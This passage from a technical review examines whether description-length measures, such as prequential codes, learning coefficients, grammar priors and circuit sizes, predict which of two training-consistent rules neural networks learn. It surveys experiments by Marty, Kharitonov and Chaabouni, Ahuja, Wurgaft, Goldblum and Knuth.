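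Preferred complexity also differs from the odds between two rules. It describes the typical function of a random network, which depends on how many functions exist at each level of complexity. In the chaotic tanh networks that Mingard and colleagues studied, for example, almost every random network computed a complex function, although each of the simplest functions was far more probable than average. A network can therefore have a high preferred complexity and still be more likely to compute the simpler of two given rules.

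The prefactor might affect the choice of cue in other ways. A larger prefactor makes any given change in the weights move the units' inputs further, so it must have some effect on training, although Teney and colleagues say that it avoids the optimisation side effects of larger weights.

In the 2025 follow-up, Teney and colleagues let an algorithm design the activation function, the curve that turns a unit's input into its output, by adjusting about 50 points on it. An inner loop trained a network with the curve held fixed, and an outer loop then changed the curve to improve the network's accuracy on validation images. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and both predicted the label. They optimised one curve on validation images in which only the digit predicted the label, and another on images in which only the photograph did.

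An ordinary ReLU network relied entirely on the digit and scored no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. A network with the curve optimised for photographs relied more on the photograph, but not as much as a ReLU network trained on data in which only the photograph was informative. With enough further training, the network with the optimised curve went back to relying mainly on the digit.

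The outer loop used images on which the cues disagreed, so this experiment doesn't test whether complexity predicts the choice. The paper measures complexity as the total amount by which the output rises and falls along straight lines between training images, but it uses this to compare networks rather than cues. The experiment does show that the choice depends on the activation function, which is a problem for any description length in a fixed language. Changing the activation function doesn't change the length of either rule, so if the change reverses the choice, the same two lengths can't correctly predict the winner in both networks.

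A defender of the bound could argue that it applies only to simple maps. Fifty points at 16 bits each add 800 bits to the network's description, which is more than enough to encode a preference for photographs. This argument is reasonable for the follow-up but weaker for the earlier experiment, where changing a single number altered how much the network relied on each cue.

### Why image cues and Boolean rules stay apart

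Researchers who study image cues often cite the work on random Boolean networks, as Scimeca and colleagues and Marty and colleagues do. But they rarely use its measurements, mainly because there is no agreed way to represent an image cue as a string that can be compressed.

The images that Scimeca and colleagues used are close to the best case for measuring LZ. The full set contains 2,949,120 images, one for every combination of four colours, three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations and 1,024 positions. Each cue gives every image a label, so one could write the labels as a finite string, but only after choosing an order for the images. If the list varies the properties systematically, every cue produces a regular pattern of runs, and any small differences in LZ depend on which property varies fastest. The same artefact separated "copy the first input" from "copy the fourth input". Sorting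 the images by their pixel values would avoid it, but LZ would then depend on the order in which one reads the pixels.

*Neural Redshift* gets around the lack of an order by drawing straight lines between random corners of the input space and recording the network's output along them. This works for a network because it gives an output for any input, but it doesn't work for a cue like "which digit is this?". A corner of the input space is an image in which every pixel takes one of its two extreme values at random, and such an image contains no digit. A trained digit classifier could supply the missing outputs, but the resulting string would describe the classifier's behaviour on noise as much as it described the cue.

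Boolean rules have no such gaps, but the researchers who used them were studying ordinary generalisation, which doesn't require two rules that fit the training data equally well. People who study shortcuts tend to have more practical concerns, such as whether a classifier recognises a water bird by its feathers or by the lake behind it. Training time or ease of decoding may be enough for them, and both are much easier to measure than description length. A competing-cue experiment on Boolean rules would be easy to run, but they would learn little about photographs from it.

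## What happens when the network itself supplies the description length?

Researchers don't have to turn an image cue into a string if a network does the encoding. Prequential coding measures how many bits it takes to send a list of labels when the sender and receiver each have a copy of the same learning network. It works for any input the network can process, including photographs. The description length depends on the network, so the same rule can take more bits with one network than with another.

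### Sending labels with a network that learns

The sender, Alice, and the receiver, Bob, both have the inputs, but only Alice has the labels. They have agreed on the architecture, the initial weights, the order of the inputs and every detail of training, including the random numbers.

1. Both give the first input to their untrained networks, which assign a probability to each possible label.
2. Alice sends the true label in a code that spends −log₂ p bits on a label with probability p.
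3. Bob decodes the label. Both train on this example in exactly the same way, so their networks remain identical.
4. They move on to the next input and use the updated network to encode its label.

The prequential code length is the total,

L_preq = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where pᵢ₋₁ is the network after training on the first i − 1 labels. If the cue is very easy and the network gives the true labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99 in turn, they cost 1, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.01 bits, or about 1.4 bits altogether. Retraining after every label is usually too slow, so researchers send the labels in blocks.

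In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Blier and Ollivier used a convolutional network to encode the MNIST training labels in 4,100 bits, about 2% of what the labels would take without a model.

Alice never sends a weight, yet Bob ends up with the trained network as well as the labels. This suggests splitting the total in two. If Bob had owned the final network from the start, the labels would have cost only its own loss on them. Researchers read the excess as the number of bits that describe the learned model:

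L(model) ≈ Σᵢ [−log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) + log₂ p_final(yᵢ | xᵢ)].

On a plot of loss against the number of examples, the description length is the area between the learning curve and its final level. In the four-label example, it is about 1.35 bits. A cue that the network learns from fewer examples has a smaller area and therefore a shorter description.

It is less clear whether the excess describes the model. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call this interpretation heuristic, because every bit that Alice sends encodes a label. They prove a more careful version for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. On average, the excess is at least as large as the description length of the final weights, in a code that assigns short codewords to weights that training often produces on the training inputs. The proof also requires a condition that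 they can't verify directly.

The theorem doesn't help with tied cues. Its code averages over all the sets of labels that the source of the data might attach to the inputs. When a cue fixes every label, only one set is possible, so the theorem's description length is zero for every such cue. The experiments are more encouraging. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR10, the excess had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss. On a harder data set, though, three networks that had barely learned the training labels had a negative excess, and a description length can't be negative.

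The excess also depends on which final loss one subtracts. Yang and colleagues use the loss on the training data, while Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use the loss on new data. If a network memorises random yes-or-no labels, subtracting the training loss leaves an excess of at least about one bit per label. Subtracting the loss on new data leaves approximately zero, because the network has learned nothing that helps with new examples.

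### Tied rules in sequence tasks

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, applied prequential coding to rules that fit the training data equally well. They trained networks to turn one sequence of symbols into another, sometimes from a single example. They compared a convolutional network, a transformer and two LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time. One of the LSTMs also had attention, which gives a network direct access to any part of the input. In the main experiments they trained each network from 100 random seeds on four tasks:

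- **Count or memorise.** The training example maps l copies of *a* to l copies of *b*. Given m copies of *a*, a network that counts will output m copies of *b*, while one that memorises will output l again.
- **Add or multiply.** The example maps l copies of *a* to 2l copies of *b*. For m copies, the candidate outputs have length m + l, 2m or always 2l.
- **Hierarchical or linear.** The four examples have the form *aaaabaaaa* → *b*, with depth 4. The hierarchical rule outputs the middle symbol and the linear rule outputs the fifth. The test inputs are longer or shorter, so the middle symbol is no longer the fifth.
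- **Compose or memorise.** Each of 40 symbols has a translation, and the word *thrice* before a symbol triples its translation. The network sees *thrice* with only some of the symbols. With the others it can either triple the translation or ignore the word.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni counted how many seeds followed each rule perfectly at test and computed a code length for each rule in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Alice first sends the training examples, which they don't count toward the length, and then the test inputs with the outputs that the rule gives. Their results for the hierarchical-or-linear task are below.

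| Network | Seeds following the hierarchical rule | Seeds following the linear rule | Code length, hierarchical | Code length, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 5% | 0% | 31.04 | 61.84 |
| LSTM with attention | 30% | 0% | 26.32 | 57.20 |
| Convolutional | 0% | 100% | 202.64 | 0.00 |
| Transformer | 69% | 0% | 4.84 | 35.04 |

(The running text of the paper gives 1.21 for the transformer, exactly a quarter of 4.84, probably because Alice sends these test examples in blocks of four.)

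The transformer and the convolutional network chose opposite rules, so no description length that ignores the architecture can predict both choices. Changing the activation function raised the same problem for image cues. These results are consistent with the simplicity bound, since each network can fall below the limit in its own way.

The add-or-multiply task raises a different problem, because here one architecture reversed its choice. These are the results for the LSTM without attention.

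| Length of the training example | Seeds that add | Seeds that multiply | Code length, add | Code length, multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 0% | 17.12 | 50.83 |
| 10 | 95% | 1% | 0.68 | 26.58 |
| 15 | 7% | 65% | 19.24 | 4.67 |
| 20 | 0% | 94% | 25.42 | 0.31 |

The program for "output twice as many" is the same in every row. The program for "output l more" has to contain the number l, and in binary, 20 takes one more bit than 10. Under a 2^(−K) prior, raising l from 10 to 20 should therefore roughly double the odds in favour of multiplying. In the experiment, the odds went from 95 to 1 for adding to at least 94 to 1 for multiplying, a change by a factor of about 9,000, or 13 bits.

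A defender of description length could measure it in a language that writes numbers as tally marks, where 20 takes ten more marks than 10. That choice has some basis, because the sequences in the task are themselves tallies, but the defender would be making it after seeing the result.

The same LSTM behaved similarly when the training example tripled the input. With a training input of length 5, 49% of seeds learned to add 10 to the input length. At length 10, 92% doubled the input length and added 10, and at length 20, 78% tripled it. Kharitonov and Chaabouni suggest that these networks avoid adding very large numbers. If so, the preference reflects something about how LSTMs count, which one wouldn't learn from the length of a program in an ordinary language.

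Changing network size reversed a preference in only 3 of 136 settings. One was a transformer that switched from memorising to composing when it represented each symbol with 256 numbers instead of 16. The LSTM without attention counted in every run at the usual rate of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. With no dropout, it never counted perfectly and its code length favoured memorising. None of these changes affects the program for either rule.

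Kharitonov and Chaabouni conclude that a learner is more likely to follow whichever rule has the shorter description length. Their measure makes this conclusion partly true by construction. Alice encodes the outputs for inputs where the rules disagree, using a network that has just trained on inputs where they agree. If that network always picks the fifth symbol, the linear rule's outputs take almost no bits to encode. They point out that if Alice sent all the test outputs in one block, the code length would simply be the trained network's loss on them. The code length is a sensitive measure of a preference, which helps when hardly any seed follows either rule perfectly, but it doesn't predict the preference from anything independent of it.

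Sending the outputs in smaller blocks also shows how quickly the network would learn a rule if it saw a few more examples. Measured this way, one rule can have a shorter code even though networks follow another more often. Among ten-layer LSTMs without attention, 47% memorised and 6% counted, yet counting had the shorter average code, at 16.89 nats against 22.02. That difference wasn't statistically significant.

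### Predicting when a network switches cues

Marty and colleagues measured description length separately from the network's choice between cues. Their images show a handwritten digit in red or green, and the label depends on whether the digit is at least 5. Each image comes from one of two environments, in which the colours have opposite meanings. Some images also have a watermark, a column of 32 binary pixels at the right edge. Each environment has its own bank of K random watermark patterns, so the watermark identifies the environment. The watermark alone does not predict the label, but combined with the colour it determines the label exactly.

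The experiments cover two situations. In the first, the digit always gives the right label, colour gives it in 75% of images, and there is no watermark. In the second, 15% of the labels are flipped, so the digit is right only 85% of the time. Colour alone is useless there because the environments are equally common. Colour and watermark together predict every label, including the flipped ones.

To measure a cue, they shuffled everything else in the images so that only this cue was informative, trained networks on sets of increasing size, and calculated the excess. This gives the rule bits in a two-part description of the original data. For N training images, the total is

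L(cue) + N × loss(cue),

where the loss is the number of bits per label that remain once the network has learned the cue. A cheap but unreliable cue wins when N is small, and a more expensive, more reliable one wins when N is large. For colour and digit the totals are equal at

N* = [L(digit) − L(colour)] / [loss(colour) − loss(digit)].

If colour is right 75% of the time, encoding each label from colour takes 0.81 bits, while encoding it from the digit takes almost none. If the digit rule were 1,000 bits longer than the colour rule, the switch from colour to digit would come at about 1,230 images, or at about 2,130 if colour were right 90% of the time. Marty and colleagues also allowed for partly learned cues, such as the rough outline of a digit, and chose the option with the shortest total description for each number of images.

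They then trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on images that contained all the cues. To find out which cue a network used, they shuffled one cue at a time in the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976 and were close to equal. Making colour less reliable moved the switch to smaller training sets, as predicted.

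The theory is less accurate about how abruptly the networks switch cues. It predicts a sudden switch, but the networks switched gradually, probably using both cues for a while. Marty and colleagues attribute this mismatch to their assumption that each candidate uses its own separate features, and say that real tasks have many partly predictive features that aren't easy to separate. They tested only simple networks and small images because every point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch.

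The cues in these experiments differ both in length and in how well they predict the label, so the correlation is evidence for the whole trade-off between length and fit rather than for rule length alone. If both cues fitted every label, the denominator of N* would be zero, and there would be no switch point to include in the correlation.

The experiments on the size of the watermark bank come closest to isolating rule length. A larger bank makes the watermark rule longer without changing how well it predicts, and the networks needed more data to adopt it. Because the patterns are random, the rule also gets longer in practically any description language. With 50 patterns per environment, there are about 2^96 ways to divide the 100 patterns into two equal banks, so specifying the division typically takes about 96 bits. Kolmogorov complexity therefore predicts the same delay. But the delay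 could also be because a network can't learn a pattern it hasn't seen. With 100 equally common patterns, it takes about 520 images on average for all of them to appear at least once.

A simpler theory that doesn't use description length might also predict the switch points in general. On this theory, a network relies on whichever cue would give it the lower loss at a given N, so the switch comes where the two cues' *current* losses are equal. The description-length formula also becomes simpler if we allow for partly learned cues. If a cue has the same loss in the single-cue data as in the original images, its lowest total at N is the prequential code length of N labels sent with that cue alone. The predicted switch then comes where the two cues' *cumulative* losses are equal.

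These two predictions would usually increase and decrease together, so a high correlation with one would probably mean a high correlation with the other. Suppose that predicting each label from the digit takes 1 bit for the first 100 images and 10/√n bits after n images, while predicting it from colour takes a constant number of bits. If colour is right 75% of the time, the current losses cross at about 150 images and the cumulative losses at about 310. If colour is right 90% of the time, they cross at about 450 and 1,360. How close the points are to the line of equality is better evidence for description length, because the two predictions differ in size, but Marty and colleagues don't report a comparison.

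### Is the prediction circular?

Marty and colleagues explicitly define a simple model as one that a network learns quickly. They measure learning speed with the same kind of network whose choice they want to predict. One could object that their results show only that networks prefer the cues they learn easily, which resembles the trivial kind of simplicity that worries Carlsmith.

The objection would be fair if Marty and colleagues had defined a rule's length as −log₂ P(f). But they measure each cue alone and predict what happens when the cues appear together, and this prediction could fail. For example, once a network gets most labels right by using colour, the remaining errors may be too small for it to learn much about digits. It would then need far more data to switch than the single-cue measurements suggest. Earlier researchers called this kind of effect gradient starvation. However,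 the observed switch points were not far from the predicted ones.

The result supports a theory about learning, but it leaves open whether networks are biased towards rules with short programs. A rule can have a short program and still be hard for a network to learn, as five-input parity was for Mingard and colleagues' networks. Such a rule would have a long prequential code. If a network relied on an easier cue instead, the prequential prediction would be correct even if the easier cue had the longer program.

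Like a parameter count, a prequential code gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest program. A program that contains the training procedure and Alice's message can reconstruct all the labels from the inputs, but the training code alone may take thousands of bits. Of two cues, the one with the lower limit could therefore have the greater true length.

Predicting which cue a network will use at a given N also takes more training than finding out directly. A direct test requires training the network once on the mixed data, whereas the code lengths require many training runs for each cue. This doesn't count against the theory as an explanation, but it means that nobody can use it to predict the behaviour of a large model before training anything similar.

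### Compressed weights and local geometry

Compressing the trained weights would measure the model more directly. The parameter counts of Scimeca and colleagues are a crude version of this idea. A two-part code can compress the weights, but Yang and colleagues point out that it requires rounding them, and the chosen precision affects the result. Bayesian codes replace fixed rounding with a probability distribution over weights, which is notoriously hard to estimate for modern networks according to *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (2022). That paper credits Blier and Ollivier with showing that prequential codes are much shorter. One could train a network on each of two cues, compress both sets of weights, and predict that a network given both cues will use the one whose weights compress to the smaller file, but I found no study that does this.

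Another learner-relative measure has reached an experiment with tied rules. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as one demands a lower loss. Write vol(ε) for the volume of weights near a solution whose loss is within ε of it. Then

λ = −lim log₂ [vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)] as ε → 0,

which is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time one halves the permitted error. For a bowl-shaped minimum in d dimensions, λ is d/2. If some changes to the weights leave the loss the same, λ is lower.

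For two solutions a and b with equal loss on n training examples, singular learning theory gives Bayesian odds of roughly n^(λ_b − λ_a) in favour of a. If λ_b exceeds λ_a by 2, the odds rise from 10,000 to 1 with 100 examples to a million to 1 with 1,000. They rise because more data require the weights to be closer to an exact solution, and the permitted volume shrinks faster around b than around a. Under a 2^(−K) prior, by contrast, more agreement inputs never change the odds between two rules that fit them all.

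Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used λ to influence which of two rules a network learns when both fit the training data perfectly. They trained transformers to classify strings of brackets. One rule checks whether the brackets are properly nested, and the other checks only whether there are equally many opening and closing brackets. The string "())(" passes the second test but not the first. They estimated how much each training example affected the λ of each solution, then changed the data to raise the λ of the rule they didn't want. When they retrained the networks, the proportion following each rule shifted.

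This intervenes on the measured quantity, so it is better evidence that λ matters than a correlation over a few cues would be. But it is further from a prediction based on the rules themselves, because one can only measure λ at a particular set of weights and so first needs a network that follows each rule. The same rule may also have a different λ in another architecture.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also uses the coefficient, to study why some networks begin to generalise long after memorising their training data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses it to predict that agents will learn simple, poor strategies before complex, good ones. All these applications to trained networks depend on gradient descent behaving somewhat like Bayesian updating. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis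 rather than a theorem, though they count their own results as evidence for it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometry predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

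## Can the rules be measured in a language fixed in advance?

Measuring a rule with prequential codes or the local learning coefficient requires training networks first. The alternative is to write each rule in an explicit language, such as a grammar or a programming language, and count its length there. How far we can trust the comparison then depends on who chose the language, whether they chose it before seeing what the networks did, whether another reasonable language would make the other rule shorter, and whether both rules fit the training data equally well.

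### Two grammars for the same sentences

Kharitonov and Chaabouni's hierarchical-or-linear task is a simplified version of an old problem about how English forms questions. To turn "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a speaker puts "does" at the front. A learner could describe this as moving the first auxiliary verb (the linear rule) or the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule). The rules give different results for "my walrus who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule wrongly moves "doesn't".

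Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained transformers from scratch on five tasks of this kind, with training data that fitted both rules. Only networks that learned to predict every word, as language models do, followed the hierarchical rule consistently across the tasks. In the English question task, they averaged about 75% on sentences where the rules disagree. Networks that learned to predict only the answer mostly did much worse. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) had reported a strong preference for linear rules, and Ahuja and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective.

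This seems to count against description length, since "move the first auxiliary" seems shorter than any rule that mentions clauses. Ahuja and colleagues reply that a language model has to predict whole sentences, so one should measure the length of a grammar that covers all of them. If phrases make the rest of the grammar shorter, a rule that refers to phrases adds little length. Carlsmith makes a similar point about goals that refer to concepts a model already has. If this is right, it may be a mistake to compare cue rules by their length in isolation.

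Their scoring method comes from *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier, 2010), which is about children rather than networks. Perfors and her colleagues asked whether a child must be born knowing that sentences consist of nested phrases. They gave several kinds of grammar equal prior probability and compared them on 2,336 sentence types from adults' speech to one child. They concluded that an ideal learner could infer phrase structure from such speech.

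The score of a grammar G on data D is

P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) × P(G).

The prior P(G) treats the grammar as the outcome of a series of random choices: how many phrase symbols it has, how many rules each symbol has, and what each rule contains. In the version Ahuja and colleagues used, each extra symbol or rule halves the probability, before accounting for the rule's contents. Taking −log₂ of the prior and of the sentences' probability under the grammar gives a two-part description length: bits for the grammar plus bits for the sentences.

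Ahuja and colleagues applied this to a simpler task, choosing the singular or plural form of a verb. After "my zebra by the yaks", the hierarchical rule requires "swims", to match "zebra", and the linear rule requires "swim", to match the nearest noun. They wrote the hierarchical rule as a context-free grammar, which can nest phrases inside phrases, and the linear rule as a regular grammar, which builds a sentence one word at a time. The training set contained only sentences that both grammars generate. A large version had 120 sentence types, such as "determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb", and a small version had 12.

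They also scored a flat grammar, which lists the training sentence types, and a one-state grammar, which lets any word category follow any other. The table shows their figures converted from natural logarithms to bits, so some totals are off by one because of rounding.

| Grammar | Large set: grammar | Large set: sentences | Large set: total | Small set: grammar | Small set: sentences | Small set: total |
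|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free (hierarchical) | 529 | 922 | 1,451 | 244 | 49 | 293 |
| Regular (linear) | 893 | 889 | 1,782 | 274 | 43 | 317 |
| Flat | 6,589 | 828 | 7,417 | 405 | 43 | 449 |
| One-state | 84 | 3,314 | 3,398 | 74 | 175 | 248 |

On the large set, the hierarchical grammar has the shortest total by about 330 bits. Sentences in this set can have relative clauses on both the subject and the object. A context-free grammar can define a noun phrase once and reuse it in both places, while a regular grammar has to repeat much of the definition. The networks also followed the hierarchical rule, choosing the right main verb in nearly 100% of test sentences. Always matching the first noun would give the same score, but only 33% on a stricter test that requires every verb in the sentence to be right, and the trained networks scored much higher than 33% on that test.

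On the small set, the hierarchical grammar is still about 24 bits shorter than the linear one, which corresponds to odds of more than ten million to one. But the networks showed no bias toward either rule, and those with only two layers followed the linear rule. The prediction therefore failed by the standard of Ahuja and colleagues, who had described their method as picking the better of these two grammars and checking whether the network generalised accordingly.

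They point out that the one-state grammar had the shortest total, so neither rule was optimal. This explanation isn't very convincing, because a one-state grammar also allows "the zebra swim". A network that had adopted it would make such mistakes even on the training sentence types, which seems unlikely after 200,000 training steps on only 12 of them.

An appendix suggests a better explanation. Ahuja and colleagues ran a search that merged grammar symbols whenever this shortened the total description length. On the small set, the merged context-free grammar was the shortest, and it generated sentences that follow the linear rule as well as sentences that follow the hierarchical one. A network with this grammar would have no clear preference between the rules, which matches what they observed. The results for the two-layer networks remain unexplained, because the score doesn't depend on the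 number of layers.

### How firm is the order of the grammars?

Perfors and colleagues developed this scoring method for a different purpose over a decade before Ahuja and colleagues used it, so it was not tuned to transformers. This is an advantage over most measures of cue complexity. However, Ahuja and colleagues wrote the grammars themselves. They also used the large set to compare training objectives, so they probably knew how networks behaved on it before they scored the grammars.

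The hierarchical grammar beat the linear one on the large set under all 49 tested combinations of penalties for extra symbols and extra rules. This suggests that the order doesn't depend on the exact size of the penalties, but all 49 scores used the same two grammars in the same format.

The comparison depends heavily on how each grammar is written. On the large set, the merging search shortened the regular grammar's rules by 326 bits and the context-free grammar's by only 32, and the gap between the totals fell from about 330 bits to just under 100. Most of the original gap came from stating the linear rule at unnecessary length. The search takes the best single merge at each step, so it could have missed even shorter grammars. Ahuja and colleagues used only regular grammars for the linear rule, but one could also write it as a context-free grammar, since regular grammars are a special case,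 and reuse parts of it in the same way.

The grammars' ranking also depends on how many times one counts each sentence. Both grammars generate every training sentence, but the original regular grammar, which is the linear one, gives them a slightly higher probability, and this saves 33 bits over the 120 sentence types. Ahuja and colleagues count each type once. If one encoded each type about a dozen times, the savings would outweigh the linear grammar's longer rules and make its total shorter. The networks trained on 50,000 sentences, or more than 400 per type. At that count, the flat grammar would have the shortest total, because its 6,589 bits of rules would be a small part of the message.

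Counting types is reasonable for describing the structure of a language rather than how often people use each construction. But a network's training loss counts every sentence, so counting types needs some justification when the aim is to predict a network. The two rules are also not exactly tied, unlike two cues that each predict every label with certainty.

Finally, the score favours the same grammar throughout training, but the networks' behaviour changes, so that grammar can at best describe how they behave at the end. The networks fitted the training data long before they generalised hierarchically. Ahuja and colleagues took a network partway through training on English questions, when it was right on 30% of the disagreement inputs, and removed some of its attention heads (components that combine information from different words). Depending on which heads they removed, the remaining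 subnetwork followed either the hierarchical rule or the linear rule perfectly. They could still find both subnetworks late in training, even as the whole network moved towards the hierarchical rule.

### Memorising or generalising

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) include training time in their prediction. They study in-context learning, in which a trained network picks up a pattern from its input without changing its weights. In one of their three settings, a transformer sees a series of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. Training uses a fixed number of urns, each holding, for example, eight kinds of ball in its own proportions.

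There are two good ways to do this. A memorising predictor stores the training urns and averages their proportions, weighting each urn by how likely it is to have produced the series. A generalising predictor estimates the proportions from only the balls drawn so far. The transformers behaved like the memorising predictor when there were few urns and like the generalising one when there were many. At intermediate numbers, they often generalised first and memorised later.

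To measure complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a Python program and bundled it with the data it needs, such as the table of urns. They compressed each bundle with four standard compression programs and used the smallest result as K. Their formula for the log odds in favour of memorising is

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β),

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is, and K_M and K_G are the compressed sizes of the memorising and generalising predictors. They read the resulting probability as the proportion in which a single network blends the two predictors, rather than as the share of training runs that adopt each one.

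Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the constants α, β and γ to the outputs of trained networks on 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and kept the other 20% for testing. The blend predicted by the formula had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with the measured blend in each setting. They repeated this for 72 combinations of setting, network width, input length and task dimension.

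Without the complexity term, the formula would favour memorising whenever it has the lower loss, which is almost always. The complexity term is therefore why the formula predicts that networks generalise at all, and the loss term is why it predicts that they later switch to memorising. The two predictors did not fit the data equally well. If they had, ΔL would be zero and the formula would favour the shorter program however long training lasted.

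A plain 2^(−K) prior penalises complexity much too severely, as Wurgaft and colleagues found when they removed the fitted exponent β. A β below 1 shrinks large differences, so with β = 0.5 the gap between programs of 10,000 and 40,000 bits counts as 100 bits instead of 30,000. The best β fell exponentially as the networks' hidden layers became wider, so a given difference in program length mattered less in wider networks. For any positive β, the compressed sizes determine which predictor the prior favours, but the strength of that preference depends on constants fitted to the networks' behaviour.

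When there are many tasks, using another programming language would be unlikely to change whether the memorising or the generalising program is shorter. With 4,096 urns and eight proportions per urn, the memorising program has to store 32,768 numbers. At 8 bits each, that is about 260,000 bits, and since the proportions are random, no language can shorten them much. The generalising program is a few lines in any ordinary language. The gap is therefore large enough for the invariance theorem to be useful. But the large gap also makes the result less specific to description length, since counting the stored tasks would probably predict a similar pattern.

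With four urns the table takes only 256 bits, and the order may depend on how the language expresses the rest of the program. Wurgaft and colleagues had this problem in another setting, where a network sees labelled items and must then label a noisy version of one of them. It can recall the label from training or copy it from earlier in the input. In three conditions with few items, the two predictors had almost the same loss, so the choice between them depended on complexity. The predictors' compressed programs were about the same size, but the networks clearly memorised.

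To repair this, the researchers multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five in those three conditions. The fit improved, although the formula still underestimated memorisation in some cases. They conclude that memorising a few items is much simpler for a transformer than copying from its input. This is plausible, and they had already warned that their measure ignores differences in how easily a transformer can implement basic operations. But they derived the factor of five from the result it was supposed to explain. The language they had chosen beforehand worked well when the programs differed greatly in size but failed when the two predictors were nearly tied.

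### Sequences with short expressions

Compressed Python and hand-written grammars give only upper limits on the length of a rule. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, avoided this by designing a language small enough to search completely. An expression can contain the number 2, the position i in the sequence, addition, multiplication and integer division, which discards the remainder. Starting from i = 0, the expression (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. Goldblum and colleagues enumerated all small expressions and recorded the length of the shortest one that produced each sequence.

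They then measured the probability that versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned to these sequences. On average, the probability fell exponentially as the shortest expression got longer. The largest version assigned simple sequences a higher probability than the smallest did.

This experiment tested a preference over sequences. It did not train a network on data that two rules fitted equally well, so it did not test a choice between cues. GPT-3 might also favour these sequences because simple number patterns are common in its training text. To examine this, Goldblum and colleagues generated strings of ten binary digits with randomly initialised GPT-2 models, which had seen no text. Strings that repeat a short block were exponentially more likely than others. This shows a bias that exists before training, but the bias is towards repetition, a much narrower kind of simplicity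 than arithmetic expressions can capture.

Goldblum and colleagues chose the operations themselves, and a different choice could change the order of particular sequences. Adding exponentiation, for instance, would let us write the powers of two with a single operation. As with LZ, this matters more for comparing two sequences than for the overall trend.

One could still use their language to set up a choice between two rules. When rounded down, i/2 and (i × i)/(2 + 2) both give 0, 0, 1 for the first three positions. The shorter expression continues with 1 and the longer one with 2, so one could compare the probabilities a model gives to these two numbers.

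## Is a clean description-length test of cue choice feasible?

Goldblum and colleagues could be sure of their lengths because they had searched every small expression in their language. A test of cue choice with the same certainty would need five things:

- The experimenter chooses the reference language before training any network.
- The lengths of the two rules don't come from the kind of network whose choice they are meant to predict.
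- The same rule is shorter in several reasonable languages.
- Both rules fit every training label.
- The experimenter reads the choice only from disagreement inputs.

A search up to October 2026 found no completed or proposed test that meets all five. The experiment by Marty and colleagues comes nearest. It measured description lengths with the learner itself and used cues that differed in how well they fitted. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) mentions Boolean designs with competing cues, in work by Qiu and others on how the complexity of core and spurious rules affects learning, and in a study by LaBonte and Muthukumar of how SGD prioritises a shortcut over an XOR rule. As that paper describes them, these studies are about how features compete during training, not about exact description lengths.

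### Exact lengths for five-input rules

A rule on five binary inputs has a 32-bit truth table, so there are about 4.3 billion (2^32) such rules. Donald Knuth found the size of the smallest circuit for each and discusses the results in section 7.1.2 of *The Art of Computer Programming*. His circuits use two-input gates, including XOR, and can reuse intermediate results.

Reordering the inputs, inverting some of them or inverting the output doesn't change the number of gates, so Knuth needed to solve only one rule from each of 616,126 groups of equivalent rules. cp4space's *Five-input Boolean circuits* (2019) explains how he built up from easy rules to harder ones. If one rule takes n gates and another takes m, joining them with a gate gives a rule that takes at most n + m + 1. Another way is to feed a gate's output into a known circuit in place of an input. A circuit that arises in neither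 way must have a restricted shape, which made the remaining search manageable. The last six groups needed extra computing, and only one group needs 12 gates.

Checking that a circuit computes the right rule is easy, but checking that no smaller circuit does is hard, so independent confirmation is useful. cp4space's *4-input 2-output Boolean circuits* (2020) reports an independent exhaustive search, added in 2022, that exactly matched Knuth's five-input table.

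The table below uses Knuth's counts, as given in *Classifying Functions with Exact Synthesis* by Haaswijk, Testa and colleagues. The last column converts gate counts to bits by listing all the rules in order of gate count and taking log₂ of the number of rules listed up to that point.

| Gates | Groups | Rules | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 1,140 | 10.3 |
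| 3 | 20 | 11,570 | 13.6 |
| 4 | 93 | 109,826 | 16.9 |
| 5 | 389 | 995,240 | 20.1 |
| 6 | 1,988 | 8,430,800 | 23.2 |
| 7 to 12 | 613,627 | about 4.3 billion | 26 to 32 |

For circuits of up to six gates, each gate adds about 3.3 bits. Unlike LZ estimates, these lengths are exact for this language, and they don't depend on how the experimenter numbers the inputs. But they are not Kolmogorov complexity, because a circuit language is not universal.

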